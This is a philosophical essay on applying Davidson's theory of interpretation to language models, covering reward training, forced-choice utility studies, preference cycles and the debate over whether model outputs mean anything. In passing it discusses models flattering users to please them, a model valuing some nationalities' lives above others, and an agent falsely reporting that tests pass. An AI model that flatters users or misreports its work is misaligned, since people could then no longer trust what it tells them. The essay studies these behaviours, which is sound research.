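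The result holds even if she cares about famine and peace. For example, a famine might have a desirability of −1 and no famine 9, while peace has 8 and no peace −2. These numbers fit her credences, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−2) are both 0, the desirability of a tautology. If saying something true adds 1, announcing famine has a desirability of 0.9 × (−1 + 1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and announcing peace has a desirability of 0.2 × (8 + 1) + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.2. Her hopes and fears cancel out because what she says doesn't change how likely famine and peace are.

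They no longer cancel out if her words can change what happens. Suppose a general has the same credences and desirabilities, but announcing peace would raise its chance from 0.2 to 0.5. The desirability of announcing it is then 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3.5. Of this, 0.5 comes from the chance that he is telling the truth, and 3 comes from making peace more likely. He now ranks peace far above famine, mainly because he wants peace.

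A flatterer's ranking of sentences to say shows neither whether he believes them nor whether he wants them to be true. Suppose a courtier cares only about pleasing the king, who likes to hear about peace. Let *s* be the sentence that there is peace. Announcing *s* is worth 1 to the courtier whether or not it is true, so its desirability is prob(*s*) × 1 + (1 − prob(*s*)) × 1 = 1, whatever his credence in *s*. Announcing famine is worth 0. He would rank peace first even if he hoped for war. At most, an interpreter could learn from his ranking what he thinks the king likes to hear.

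Davidson's test can show that the aid worker isn't ranking sentences by preference. A tautology can't be false, so saying "There will be a famine or there won't" has a desirability of 1 for her, compared with 0.9 for saying there will be a famine and 0.1 for saying there won't. If she were ranking sentences by how much she wanted them to be true, a tautology couldn't rank above both a sentence and its negation. Davidson's formula would put her credence in a famine at (1 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.125, but a credence can't be greater than 1.

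Real speakers, like those in the Rational Speech Act model, also care whether they are telling anyone something new, so even very honest people don't just state tautologies.

### What reward training changes

When developers reward a model for its answers, they put a value on saying things. One common approach aims for a high average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities. Write *p*₀(*y*) for the base model's probability of an answer *y*, *p*(*y*) for its probability after training, and *r*(*y*) for its reward. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

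$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

A higher *β* means a heavier penalty.

Suppose someone asks what next year will bring, and the base model gives "There will be a famine" a probability of 0.6 and "There will be peace" 0.4. The developers' raters give the peace answer a reward of 1 and the famine answer 0, and *β* is 0.5. If the probabilities stay as they are, the score is 0.4. Always answering "There will be peace" gets a reward of 1, but the penalty is 0.5 × log(1/0.4), or about 0.46, so the score is about 0.54.

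The best probabilities lie somewhere in between. At that point, moving a little probability from one answer to the other can't improve the score. This requires *r*(*y*) − *β* log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) to be the same for both answers, which gives

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y) \times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For famine, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. For peace, it is 0.4 × *e*², or about 2.96. Dividing 2.96 by the sum of the two gives peace a probability of about 0.83, and the score rises to about 0.63.

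Someone who can see both models' probabilities can work backwards to the reward. After training, *β* log(*p*/*p*₀) is about 0.37 for peace and −0.63 for famine. The difference of 1 is exactly the difference in reward. Sentence length and word frequency affect both models' probabilities, so their effects cancel in the ratio. In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and it often starts from a model already trained on example answers, in which case *p*₀ is that model's probability.

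The log-ratio therefore measures how much training rewarded an answer, but not what the reward was for. Raters who check facts might reward "There will be peace" because the warring sides have just signed a treaty. Raters who enjoy good news might give it the same reward without checking whether it is true. Training on either group's ratings would give the model the same probabilities for this question. To find out which kind of raters trained the model, a researcher would need questions where the true answer is unwelcome.

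The reward also depends on the prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers someone's preferences among language models, each of which gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. It proves that if these preferences satisfy four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, we can represent them by average reward, where the reward depends on both the prompt and the response. The paper calls it implausible that preferences would be independent of the prompt. For example, "There will be a famine" may be a good reply to a request for a forecast but a bad line in a wedding speech, even though the aid worker wants to avoid a famine equally in both settings.

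The trained model also may not want what the raters rewarded. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a language model's own values with a *reward model*, a program that learns from human feedback to score answers. They tried to measure those values by asking the language model to choose.

### Which would you rather were the case?

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 chat models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times, and they presented the pairs in both orders.

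This is much closer to Davidson's evidence than sentence probabilities are, because researchers ask the model which outcome it would rather have. The length and rarity of the sentences also matter less, as with assent probabilities. But researchers have to assume that the model understands the sentences as they do, the assumption Davidson wanted to avoid. It isn't obvious, for example, what "You receive a horse" would mean to a language model.

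The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility. They assumed that the utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *v*. The model chooses *x* over *y* whenever *x* happens to have the higher utility, and the probability of this is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

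Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60 per cent of the time.

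The more capable models also came closer to averaging, as the desirability axiom requires. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the expected value of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning. The axiom applies here because "A Democrat wins" is in effect a long "or" sentence about those candidates. Raw sentence probabilities usually don't average this way.

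In one disturbing result, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note, however, that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not have these preferences.

### Order, wording and cycles

GPT-4o's choices sometimes depended on the order of the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit the other choices better.

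Alternatively, GPT-4o may have a slight bias toward the letter A. It would then answer "A" in both orders whenever the difference in utility was too small to outweigh that bias. So the answers show that GPT-4o values $3,000 and the car about equally, but not that it is exactly indifferent.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes the stricter view that a model "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form" if its choice flips when the options swap places or get new labels. The paper tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. For most model families, the order of the options affected choices most at certain time horizons, which were 20 to 50 years for the Claude models.

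These two views may fit different cases. A model could respond only to surface form when outcomes are close in value and still have a stable ranking of outcomes that are far apart, such as $1,000 and $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues also repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and after long passages about software. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across these versions. But long rankings can correlate strongly even if many neighbouring outcomes have swapped places, so the ranking of distant outcomes is more trustworthy than that of close ones.

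*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports problems that averaging over orders doesn't remove. The study asked seven open models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Suppose a model picks *A* over *B* 80 per cent of the time and *B* over *C* 70 per cent of the time. If the model has a single ranking and the same kind of random noise affects every option, it should pick *A* over *C* at least 80 per cent of the time.

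The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it can fit some violations of the rule. But no choice of utilities can produce a cycle like this one.

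Chawla and colleagues suggest that the model combines several consistent rankings. Suppose one third of the authors in a speaker mixture rank three options in the order *A*, *B*, *C*, another third in the order *B*, *C*, *A*, and the rest in the order *C*, *A*, *B*. Two thirds prefer *A* to *B*, two thirds prefer *B* to *C*, and two thirds prefer *C* to *A*. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each author's ranking is consistent.

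Mixtures of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did, but the number of rankings needed varied a lot. For Gemma 4 31B, predicting choices took one ranking for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes. For OLMo 3 7B, predicting choices about city populations took nearly five, though tests on artificial data suggest that the method is less reliable with five rankings. Cities have only one correct order by population, so at least some of these rankings must reflect factual mistakes rather than different values. The models in this study were smaller than the largest ones Mazeika and colleagues tested, which may help explain why cycles were more of a problem.

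### Testing choices with representation theorems

A *representation theorem*, such as Bolker's, states the conditions under which some set of utilities or credences would explain a person's choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using such theorems to test language models. It uses theorems that apply to a finite list of choices, which avoids Rabinowicz's objection that Bolker's theorem needs more propositions than any language can express.

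One of them, Afriat's theorem, concerns shopping. Suppose a model has £10 to spend on bread and tea. When a loaf costs £1 and a packet of tea £2, it buys two loaves and four packets. When the prices are swapped, it buys four loaves and two packets. Both times it spends the full £10, although the basket it chose the other time would have cost only £8. If more bread and more tea are always better, no utility function can explain both purchases.

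According to Afriat's theorem, if a shopper's purchases never conflict in this way, even through a chain of comparisons, some utility function explains them all. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on such problems in 2023. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on an index where 1 means no measurable inconsistency, though the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved another theorem that comes closer to what Davidson wanted because it covers belief and desire together. In their setup, a model divides its money among investments that each pay out in one situation, such as rain or drought. If its choices meet a certain condition, there are credences and a utility function that jointly explain them.

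Andrews points out that a model could pass all these tests and still have terrible aims. It could also pass without wanting anything. A two-line program that always spends half its budget on bread and half on tea satisfies Afriat's condition, because someone who wanted to maximise the number of loaves times the number of packets of tea would buy the same things.

He also recommends keeping the model in one role throughout each set of questions, since it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree. He cites Wen's 2025 finding that giving models personas, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made their purchases much less consistent. An interpreter therefore has to decide whose preferences she is measuring before she can test whether they are consistent.

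In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for things. To be consistent, someone who would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a book should be willing to pay £10 to swap the book for the lamp. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. Because the questions were about someone else's preferences, this is evidence of how consistently models estimate amounts, not of what the models want.

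### Every answer is an utterance

All the forced-choice studies are open to the objection that a model may answer "A" because training rewarded that answer, not because it wants A to happen. For example, Mazeika and colleagues have models choose between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The choice is hypothetical, and a model may choose the child because people like to hear that answer.

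Even an honest answer is only indirect evidence of a preference. If the aid worker, who cares only about speaking truthfully, has to say which outcome she prefers, she will give the answer she thinks is more likely to be true. Her answer shows what she believes about her preferences, and that belief could be wrong.

One reply is that we have to infer human preferences from behaviour too, and behaviour can mislead. A voter may mark her ballot to please her husband. People's answers also change with how they are asked, as in the experiment about the disease that threatened 600 people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked. For example, they may choose one option but rate the rejected one higher on a numerical scale. If unstable answers showed that a language model had no preferences, they would also show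 that people have few.

But the same paper warns that some people answer questions on which they have no preference. We can usually look at what else a voter does. Someone who votes for a new library may also give money to it, and she will probably stop if she learns that her money is going to a car park. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, look at both verbal and nonverbal behaviour. In their view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes rational sense in light of them.

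If someone wants peace, their choices should depend on how much an act raises the chance of peace. Peace is worth 8 to them and no peace −2, a difference of 10, so an act that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. An act that raises it only to 0.3 is worth 1. They should give up something worth 2 for the first act but not for the second. They should give up nothing for an act that has no effect on peace, even if it looks like a gesture of support for peace. The courtier's choices would depend instead on what pleases the king.

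The reply about humans would therefore be good if a model's choices in words predicted what it does in other tasks, including tasks where training rewarded something else. Its behaviour should also change when it learns that an act no longer leads to the outcome. Smolin and Wilder found something similar for belief. They fitted their model of behaviour to decisions worded in two ways, and it accurately predicted what the most capable language models would do when the decisions were worded in a third way. The evidence about desire is more mixed.

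In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then perform the ones they chose, so the choice affected what happened, as with the general's announcement. The models tended to share a preference for technical work over real estate, and for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The researchers argue that the training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, including one for leisure.

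A preference between tasks may only be a preference for producing one kind of text. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a design that could help to show whether a model also cares about what its work achieves. It offers models creative and tedious tasks, and varies whether a user needs the result, a third party will use it or no one will read it. A model that cares what its work achieves should be less willing to do a tedious task when no one will read the result.

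Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 per cent of those the researchers had set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other language models judged the entries without seeing this part of the prompt.

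| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, instead of low | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well, instead of not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes didn't reliably change the quality of the essays, although the models could clearly write better when the prompt urged them to. A better essay may raise the chance of winning only slightly, so that even a strong preference gives little reason to try harder. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. But harmful outcomes did lower the quality, so the models didn't ignore what the prize would pay for. The researchers had picked harmful causes that post-training had probably taught models to avoid, so the worse writing may come from a trained reluctance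 to help with them rather than a wish to prevent the outcome.

*Value Leakage* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money. To test whether they persist because they want the recipient to have the money, a researcher could tell a model that the donation will be made whatever it does. A model that wanted the recipient to have the money would then have less reason to keep working, while one that had only learned to work hard when a prompt mentions a good cause would carry on as before.

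## Whether Davidson's method can interpret a language model

In *What Thought Requires*, Davidson says that a wrong way of detecting preferences will "yield nothing intelligible", and that we take the same attitude to measuring physical things. Someone who measures a wall with an elastic tape gets a different length each time and soon looks for another tape.

Log-probability failed in this way, since it produced credences below zero. Forced-choice questions did better, because utilities fitted many of the large models' answers. But an intelligible result doesn't prove that the method was right. An interpreter who mistook a ventriloquist's dummy for the speaker could use its consistent answers to build an intelligible theory of the dummy's tastes, even though the dummy has none.

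Consistency isn't enough to rule out such cases. The interpreter has to collect her evidence without assuming what the subject's words mean, and all of it has to come from that one subject. The subject's attitudes must respond to things the interpreter can also observe. And she can't be so charitable that anything would pass.

### Starting without a shared language

Researchers who ask a model "Which would you prefer?" assume that it understands "prefer" as they do. If it understood the word to mean the opposite, they couldn't detect the mistake using the formal part of Davidson's theory.

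Suppose an interpreter mistakes Ines's signs of dread for signs of preference, and so records her whole ranking upside down. Ines's desirabilities were −1 for a cancellation and 4 for the plane leaving. The interpreter gets 1 and −4 instead, and the formula for Ines's credence in a cancellation gives

$$\frac{0 - (-4)}{1 - (-4)} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

This is the correct credence. The upside-down ranking also satisfies the averaging condition, because a number that lies between two others still lies between them when all three change sign. It passes the test for "not both" too, since the result is the same whether a sentence ranks above a tautology or below it. The interpreter therefore gets the connectives and credences right but every desire backwards.

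An interpreter who had the ranking upside down would notice only after working out what the sentences are about. Ines would then seem to want flights to be cancelled while running to catch her plane. Davidson thinks an interpreter inevitably relies on her own values and standards of consistency, so the interpreter would suspect that she had made this mistake.

A model that only writes text can't show what its words mean through physical actions, such as running to a gate. But hardly anyone would suggest that "prefer" means "avoid" in its output, because the model uses the word appropriately in many other sentences. That is decent evidence, but only for someone who already understands those sentences.

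When we ask a model about its preferences, we have to assume what the words in the question mean. Raw sentence probabilities avoid this problem, but they don't record preferences, which Davidson's method needs. An interpreter could reasonably make the assumption provisionally, as long as she can later check it against something other than more words.

### Turing's test

Davidson explains why words alone are not enough in "Turing's Test" (1990). Alan Turing had proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Davidson removes the person from the test, because something could think and still be easy to tell apart from a human. His interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

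Suppose the object's answers look like good English and seem to show knowledge of the world. Davidson says this can't be an accident, so the answers must depend on somebody's knowledge of English, but that person may be the programmer. She could have supplied rules that connect words only with other words, in which case the object means nothing by them. The interrogator can't tell, because he never sees how the object's words are connected with things.

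Davidson therefore brings the object into the open, where the interrogator can watch it respond to things they can both observe. Even this may not settle the matter. A computer with a camera might produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog walks past because someone who knew about dogs programmed it to. Davidson thinks meaning also requires a suitable history. For example, a man who has met only "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs, would be mistaken if he called the first dog he met a "dog", because his word "dog" applies to cogs.

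We can usually assume that people learned their words from the things the words apply to. With a machine, an interrogator has to find out its history or watch it long enough to see some of that history. Davidson did not rule out thinking machines, but he thought one would have to resemble a person physically in important ways.

In *What Thought Requires*, Davidson explains why the interpreter and the speaker need to respond to the same things. Many events help to cause a belief that there is a lion nearby, including light reaching the eye and nerves firing behind it. If two people see the lion and each other's reactions, the lion is the nearest cause they share, which is a reason to think the belief is about the lion. If their reactions differ, because one hides and the other, in poor light, behaves as if he had seen a gazelle, they have a chance to discover that one of them is wrong.

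Davidson's interpreter worked out what "The coffee is ready" means by noticing that the speaker's credence in it rose when the coffee was ready. She can't do this with a model that takes in only text. The probability the model gives a sentence depends on the context *c*, and the coffee next to the computer can become ready without changing *c*. If someone types "The light on the machine has turned green", the probability of "The coffee is ready" may rise. But that only shows the interpreter that the two sentences are linked, and she still has to find out what either has to do with coffee.

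Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reply that causes can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the network's states during training. They also mention that a barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both.

Davidson considers a similar long causal chain when he discusses the computer with the camera. He accepts that knowledge of dogs must have played some part in the computer's history, but doubts that it was the right part. In another essay he is less strict, requiring only that a thought about squid somehow trace back to squid. By that standard, text written by people who had seen squid might be enough. But the interpreter would still have to trace the chain, which she can't do from the text alone.

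### Models that see and act

Goldstein and Levinstein also call the objection fragile, because many models now process images as well as text. An interpreter can point a camera at the coffee machine, ask "Is the coffee ready?" and check whether the probability of "yes" rises when the coffee is ready.

Davidson also offers a test for telling a mistake from a different meaning. A learner who says "That's a cow" in front of a bull may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or may use "cow" for both. Davidson suggests finding out when the learner agrees to "That's an udder", since a person who knows about udders has a way to tell the two animals apart. An interpreter could run the same test on a model with a set of farm photographs.

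Raw sentence probabilities would still be the wrong evidence. Given a photograph of a dog in a party hat, a good predictor of captions might give "Happy birthday, Rex!" a much higher probability than "That's a dog". Davidson deals with this case in a footnote in "Turing's Test", where he says that for two speakers to mean the same by their words, they must be disposed to hold the same sentences true, but needn't be disposed to utter the same words in the same conditions.

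Some models also act. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Palm-E, a Google system that controls a robotic limb and can pick out a bag of crisps on a counter. They also discuss coding agents, which plan software, write it, run tests and revise it when the tests fail. A coding agent's environment is a folder of code, which both the agent and the interpreter can inspect.

This lets the interpreter observe how an agent handles its own errors. Suppose the agent reports that all the tests pass, then runs them and finds that one fails. It might just change its report, or it might explain that it had read yesterday's results, and check the date next time. Davidson thinks that someone fully grasps the difference between how things seem and how they are only when she can explain errors in this way. A text-only model can write the same explanation, but the interpreter can check the agent's explanation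 against the files.

Images and tools therefore supply much of the evidence that Davidson found missing from Turing's test. This evidence doesn't show how much like us a thinking machine must be, or what history it needs. Davidson admitted that he couldn't state either requirement exactly.

### Do the words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that such a history isn't enough without the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and naturally assumes she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so what she meant by "bat" must depend partly on what she had in mind.

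Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this point from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of letters could mean something else in another language. A speaker needs intentions that connect her words with one set of conventions. These intentions can be unconscious and very simple, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models don't have even those.

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. This is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer updates a word's numbers using the words before it, so "bat" can end up with different numbers after a paragraph about cricket than after one about caves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these different numbers also need interpreting.

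They also argue that because developers train a model to predict tokens, any beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to occur together. On this view, a sentence's probability could still be a credence, but only that this string comes next. Ranking "The plane will leave" first would not show what the model believes about the plane.

But training a system for one purpose doesn't prevent it from learning other things. A student who studies chemistry only to pass an exam may still learn some chemistry. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a model on prediction could produce representations of the physical world, because knowing some physics would help it predict the next word of a physics textbook.

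Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models aren't sensitive to meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members wrote exactly the text that we write, a model trained on their text would have the same parameters and produce the same outputs as a model trained on ours.

The two bodies of text are hard to match, because what people write depends on what they mean. If "rain" means sunshine in English*, then "umbrella" might mean parasol and "wet" might mean hot. Similar changes would be needed in every weather report and every novel. We don't know whether a second reading could fit all English text equally well. If it could, no ranking of sentences would help an interpreter choose between the two readings, however many contexts she tried. Davidson's interpreter could choose between them by checking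 the weather when someone says "It's raining."

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that chatbots can still be very useful because we supply the meaning ourselves. If an ant happened to trace Sita's sentence in the sand, we would read it as English, while knowing that the ant hadn't said anything. They call the meaning we supply *ersatz meaning*, and think that pretending a chatbot is a competent speaker often helps us learn things.

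Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), think most model text has more meaning than the ant's trail. They compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful pages because a person wrote the original. Unlike a photocopier, a model also writes new sentences. They argue that these can inherit meaning too, because the model writes intelligibly as a result of training on intelligible text, and would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye designed the English* case to answer this argument.

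Names that the model invents are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training text had used it for him.

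Perhaps some human's intentions give the name "Marion Starlight" its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers, but think that a model without such training could do the task well enough. They also consider the model's creators. But one team might build a model to measure sentence probabilities, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the name referred to someone only in the second team's version. The user may have had no relevant intention either, since a program could have generated the prompt at random.

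The remaining possibility is that the reader gives the model's words their meaning. But if a frog croaked something like "rain" before every wet day, we could learn about the weather from it without the croak being an English word. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to have refuted every theory based on readers. They argue that the problem would disappear if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own, and count this as some evidence that it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the name refers to Robespierre only within our pretence.

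In the example of the two teams, both versions of the model give every sentence the same probability in the same context, so measuring these probabilities can't show that one has beliefs and the other doesn't. If the chatbot has beliefs, so does the model that the first team uses to score sentences. But that doesn't mean the scores are its beliefs.

### Whose attitudes are they?

The ventriloquist's dummy gave consistent answers because one person supplied them all. An interpreter who unknowingly mixes the answers of several people may get nonsense, even if each of them is perfectly rational.

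Suppose Ines's brother would enjoy a free night in a hotel. For him, a cancellation has a desirability of 3 and the plane leaving has −2, which makes his credence in a cancellation (0 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Ines's credence is 0.8. An interpreter who takes Ines's −1 for a cancellation and her brother's −2 for the plane leaving gets

$$\frac{0 - (-2)}{-1 - (-2)} = 2$$

That would be a credence of 200 per cent. Averaging their answers also fails, because both outcomes then have a desirability of 1, above the tautology at 0, which is impossible in Jeffrey's theory. So when a model's answers make no sense together, the method of detecting preferences may be wrong, or the answers may come from more than one subject.

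With a language model, the subject to interpret could be at least three things. It could be the network itself, which stays the same whether it is writing a villain's speech or a recipe. It could also be the assistant character that post-training produces, or the mixture of speakers behind a base model's predictions. A mixture of Ines and her brother is a poor candidate because neither of them has the mixture's average preferences.

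Goldstein and Levinstein tend to look for representations of the world in the network and for dispositions to act in the chatbot built on it. They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so one that wants to beat you at chess has no interest in the poem another was writing yesterday. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the outputs. The model would then sometimes say things it doesn't believe, like the courtier who announced peace to please the king.

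If each conversation is a separate agent, an interpreter can't simply pool answers from different conversations. She also can't ask everything in one conversation, because each question and answer becomes part of the context and may change later answers. But she can start many conversations with the same text and ask one question in each, which would be like questioning a thousand copies of Ines, all made at the same moment. The interpreter would then be interpreting the network together with that opening text, and a different opening might give her a different subject.

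If the model's goal is to please the user, the interpreter has the same subject in every conversation, but her task is harder. The probability that the model writes a sentence would depend on what it thinks the user wants, and she would have to allow for that before inferring any belief. She would also need a way to test the explanation, because "It did that to please the user" fits almost any output after the fact. To be useful, the explanation has to predict what the model will write for a user with unusual tastes.

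Much of what coding agents do appears purposeful, but Goldstein and Levinstein see problems there too. They say that the user sets the agent's goal and that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Instructions and different stages of training may also have conflicting effects on an agent's behaviour. They conclude that it is still an open question whether models have stable dispositions to act.

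### Charity and the choice of prompts

Davidson's formal theory does not allow for inconsistency, and he admits that applying it to real people takes "large doses" of charity. An interpreter can attribute some of a person's inconsistencies to ordinary mistakes. A researcher studying a language model can also reword the prompt and try again if the answers are incoherent.

This makes it easy to find coherence where there is none. Suppose a program answers "yes" or "no" at random, and a researcher asks it about five statements and their negations. Each pair of answers has a 1/2 chance of being consistent, with one "yes" and one "no", so all five are consistent with a chance of 1/32. If she tries 40 different prompts, the chance that at least one gives a perfect result is

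$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{40} \approx 0.72$$

She could publish that prompt as the way to find out what the program believes, although it believes nothing.

To avoid this mistake, she can choose the prompt using one set of statements and test it on another. The random program's chance of a perfect score on five new pairs is again only 1/32. She may still reject a prompt for a reason that doesn't depend on the answers, such as ambiguity. But she may not count incoherent answers as evidence of a bad prompt while counting coherent ones as evidence of belief.

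Lederman and Mahowald describe a broader test. Interpretationists can judge a belief-desire explanation of a system's behaviour by its accuracy, power and tractability. An accurate explanation makes correct predictions, a powerful one makes them in many circumstances that we can specify in advance, and a tractable one makes them easy to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but not powerful, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants something. By contrast, a person's desire for coffee lets us predict that she will stop wanting more after several cups and may want another tomorrow.

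They apply the test to a model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. If we assume that the model believes this, we can easily predict that it will write that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We could not in practice calculate the same outputs from the network's parameters. Attributing beliefs to the model can help us predict what it writes even when it says something false. If it invents a job at Harvard for Lu, we can predict that it will also give Lu an office in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself whenever it answered a question, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

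This suggests that interpretationists can make better use of a model's probabilities by treating the complete list of them, in every context, as behaviour to explain by attributing beliefs and desires to the model. The list would include the chance of "yes" after every question and of "A" in every forced choice, and would describe everything the model is disposed to write. Taking the ranking of sentences in one context as the model's beliefs or desires leaves out the step of explaining its behaviour.

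"The tap water is poisoned" is more probable in the forum thread, but saying that the model therefore wants the sentence to be true explains no more than saying that an apple falls because it wants to. The supposed desire predicts the ranking only because we inferred it from the ranking, and it gives us no reason to expect that the model will advise anyone to poison the water.

### Looking inside

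In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes to interpret a model from its internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis described a similar task for people, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson's interpreter, as Chalmers describes him, works only from Karl's behaviour. No one knows every physical fact about a human being, but developers can inspect every number in their own networks.

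Two networks might match in the probability they give each sentence and still work differently inside. Lewis's interpreter could use that difference to help decide what each network believes. Sentence probabilities would be a small part of this interpreter's evidence.

Davidson doubted that such knowledge would be enough. A program describes how a machine turns some symbols into others, but doesn't specify what the symbols stand for. Someone could know the whole program and still not know what the machine was thinking, or whether it was thinking at all.

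Researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents by training a *probe*, a small program that predicts something about the world from that activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes predicted from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But to train the probes, the researchers first had to label the squares. Similarly, someone training a probe for truth has to label sentences as true or false, which requires understanding them. Such probes therefore don't let Davidson's interpreter begin without understanding the language.

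In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) add that a probe for truth may detect something else, because the sentences a researcher labels as true may also be the ones that experts widely believe. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better with larger models, though researchers still disagree about what the probes detect.

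Even a perfect probe wouldn't show what role the information plays. Friedman and Duede summarise four standards that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 for counting an internal representation as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein did not design these standards for sentence probabilities, but comparing the two is useful.

| Standard | What it requires | How raw sentence probabilities do |
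|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where we would expect the model to know. | Well in some matched pairs, badly when people seldom mention the truth. |
| Coherence | It fits together logically. | Badly with "or", tautologies and equivalent sentences. |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects. | Badly, because people discuss some subjects more than others. |
| Use | It guides what the model does. | Well, but only because it is the chance of writing the sentence. |

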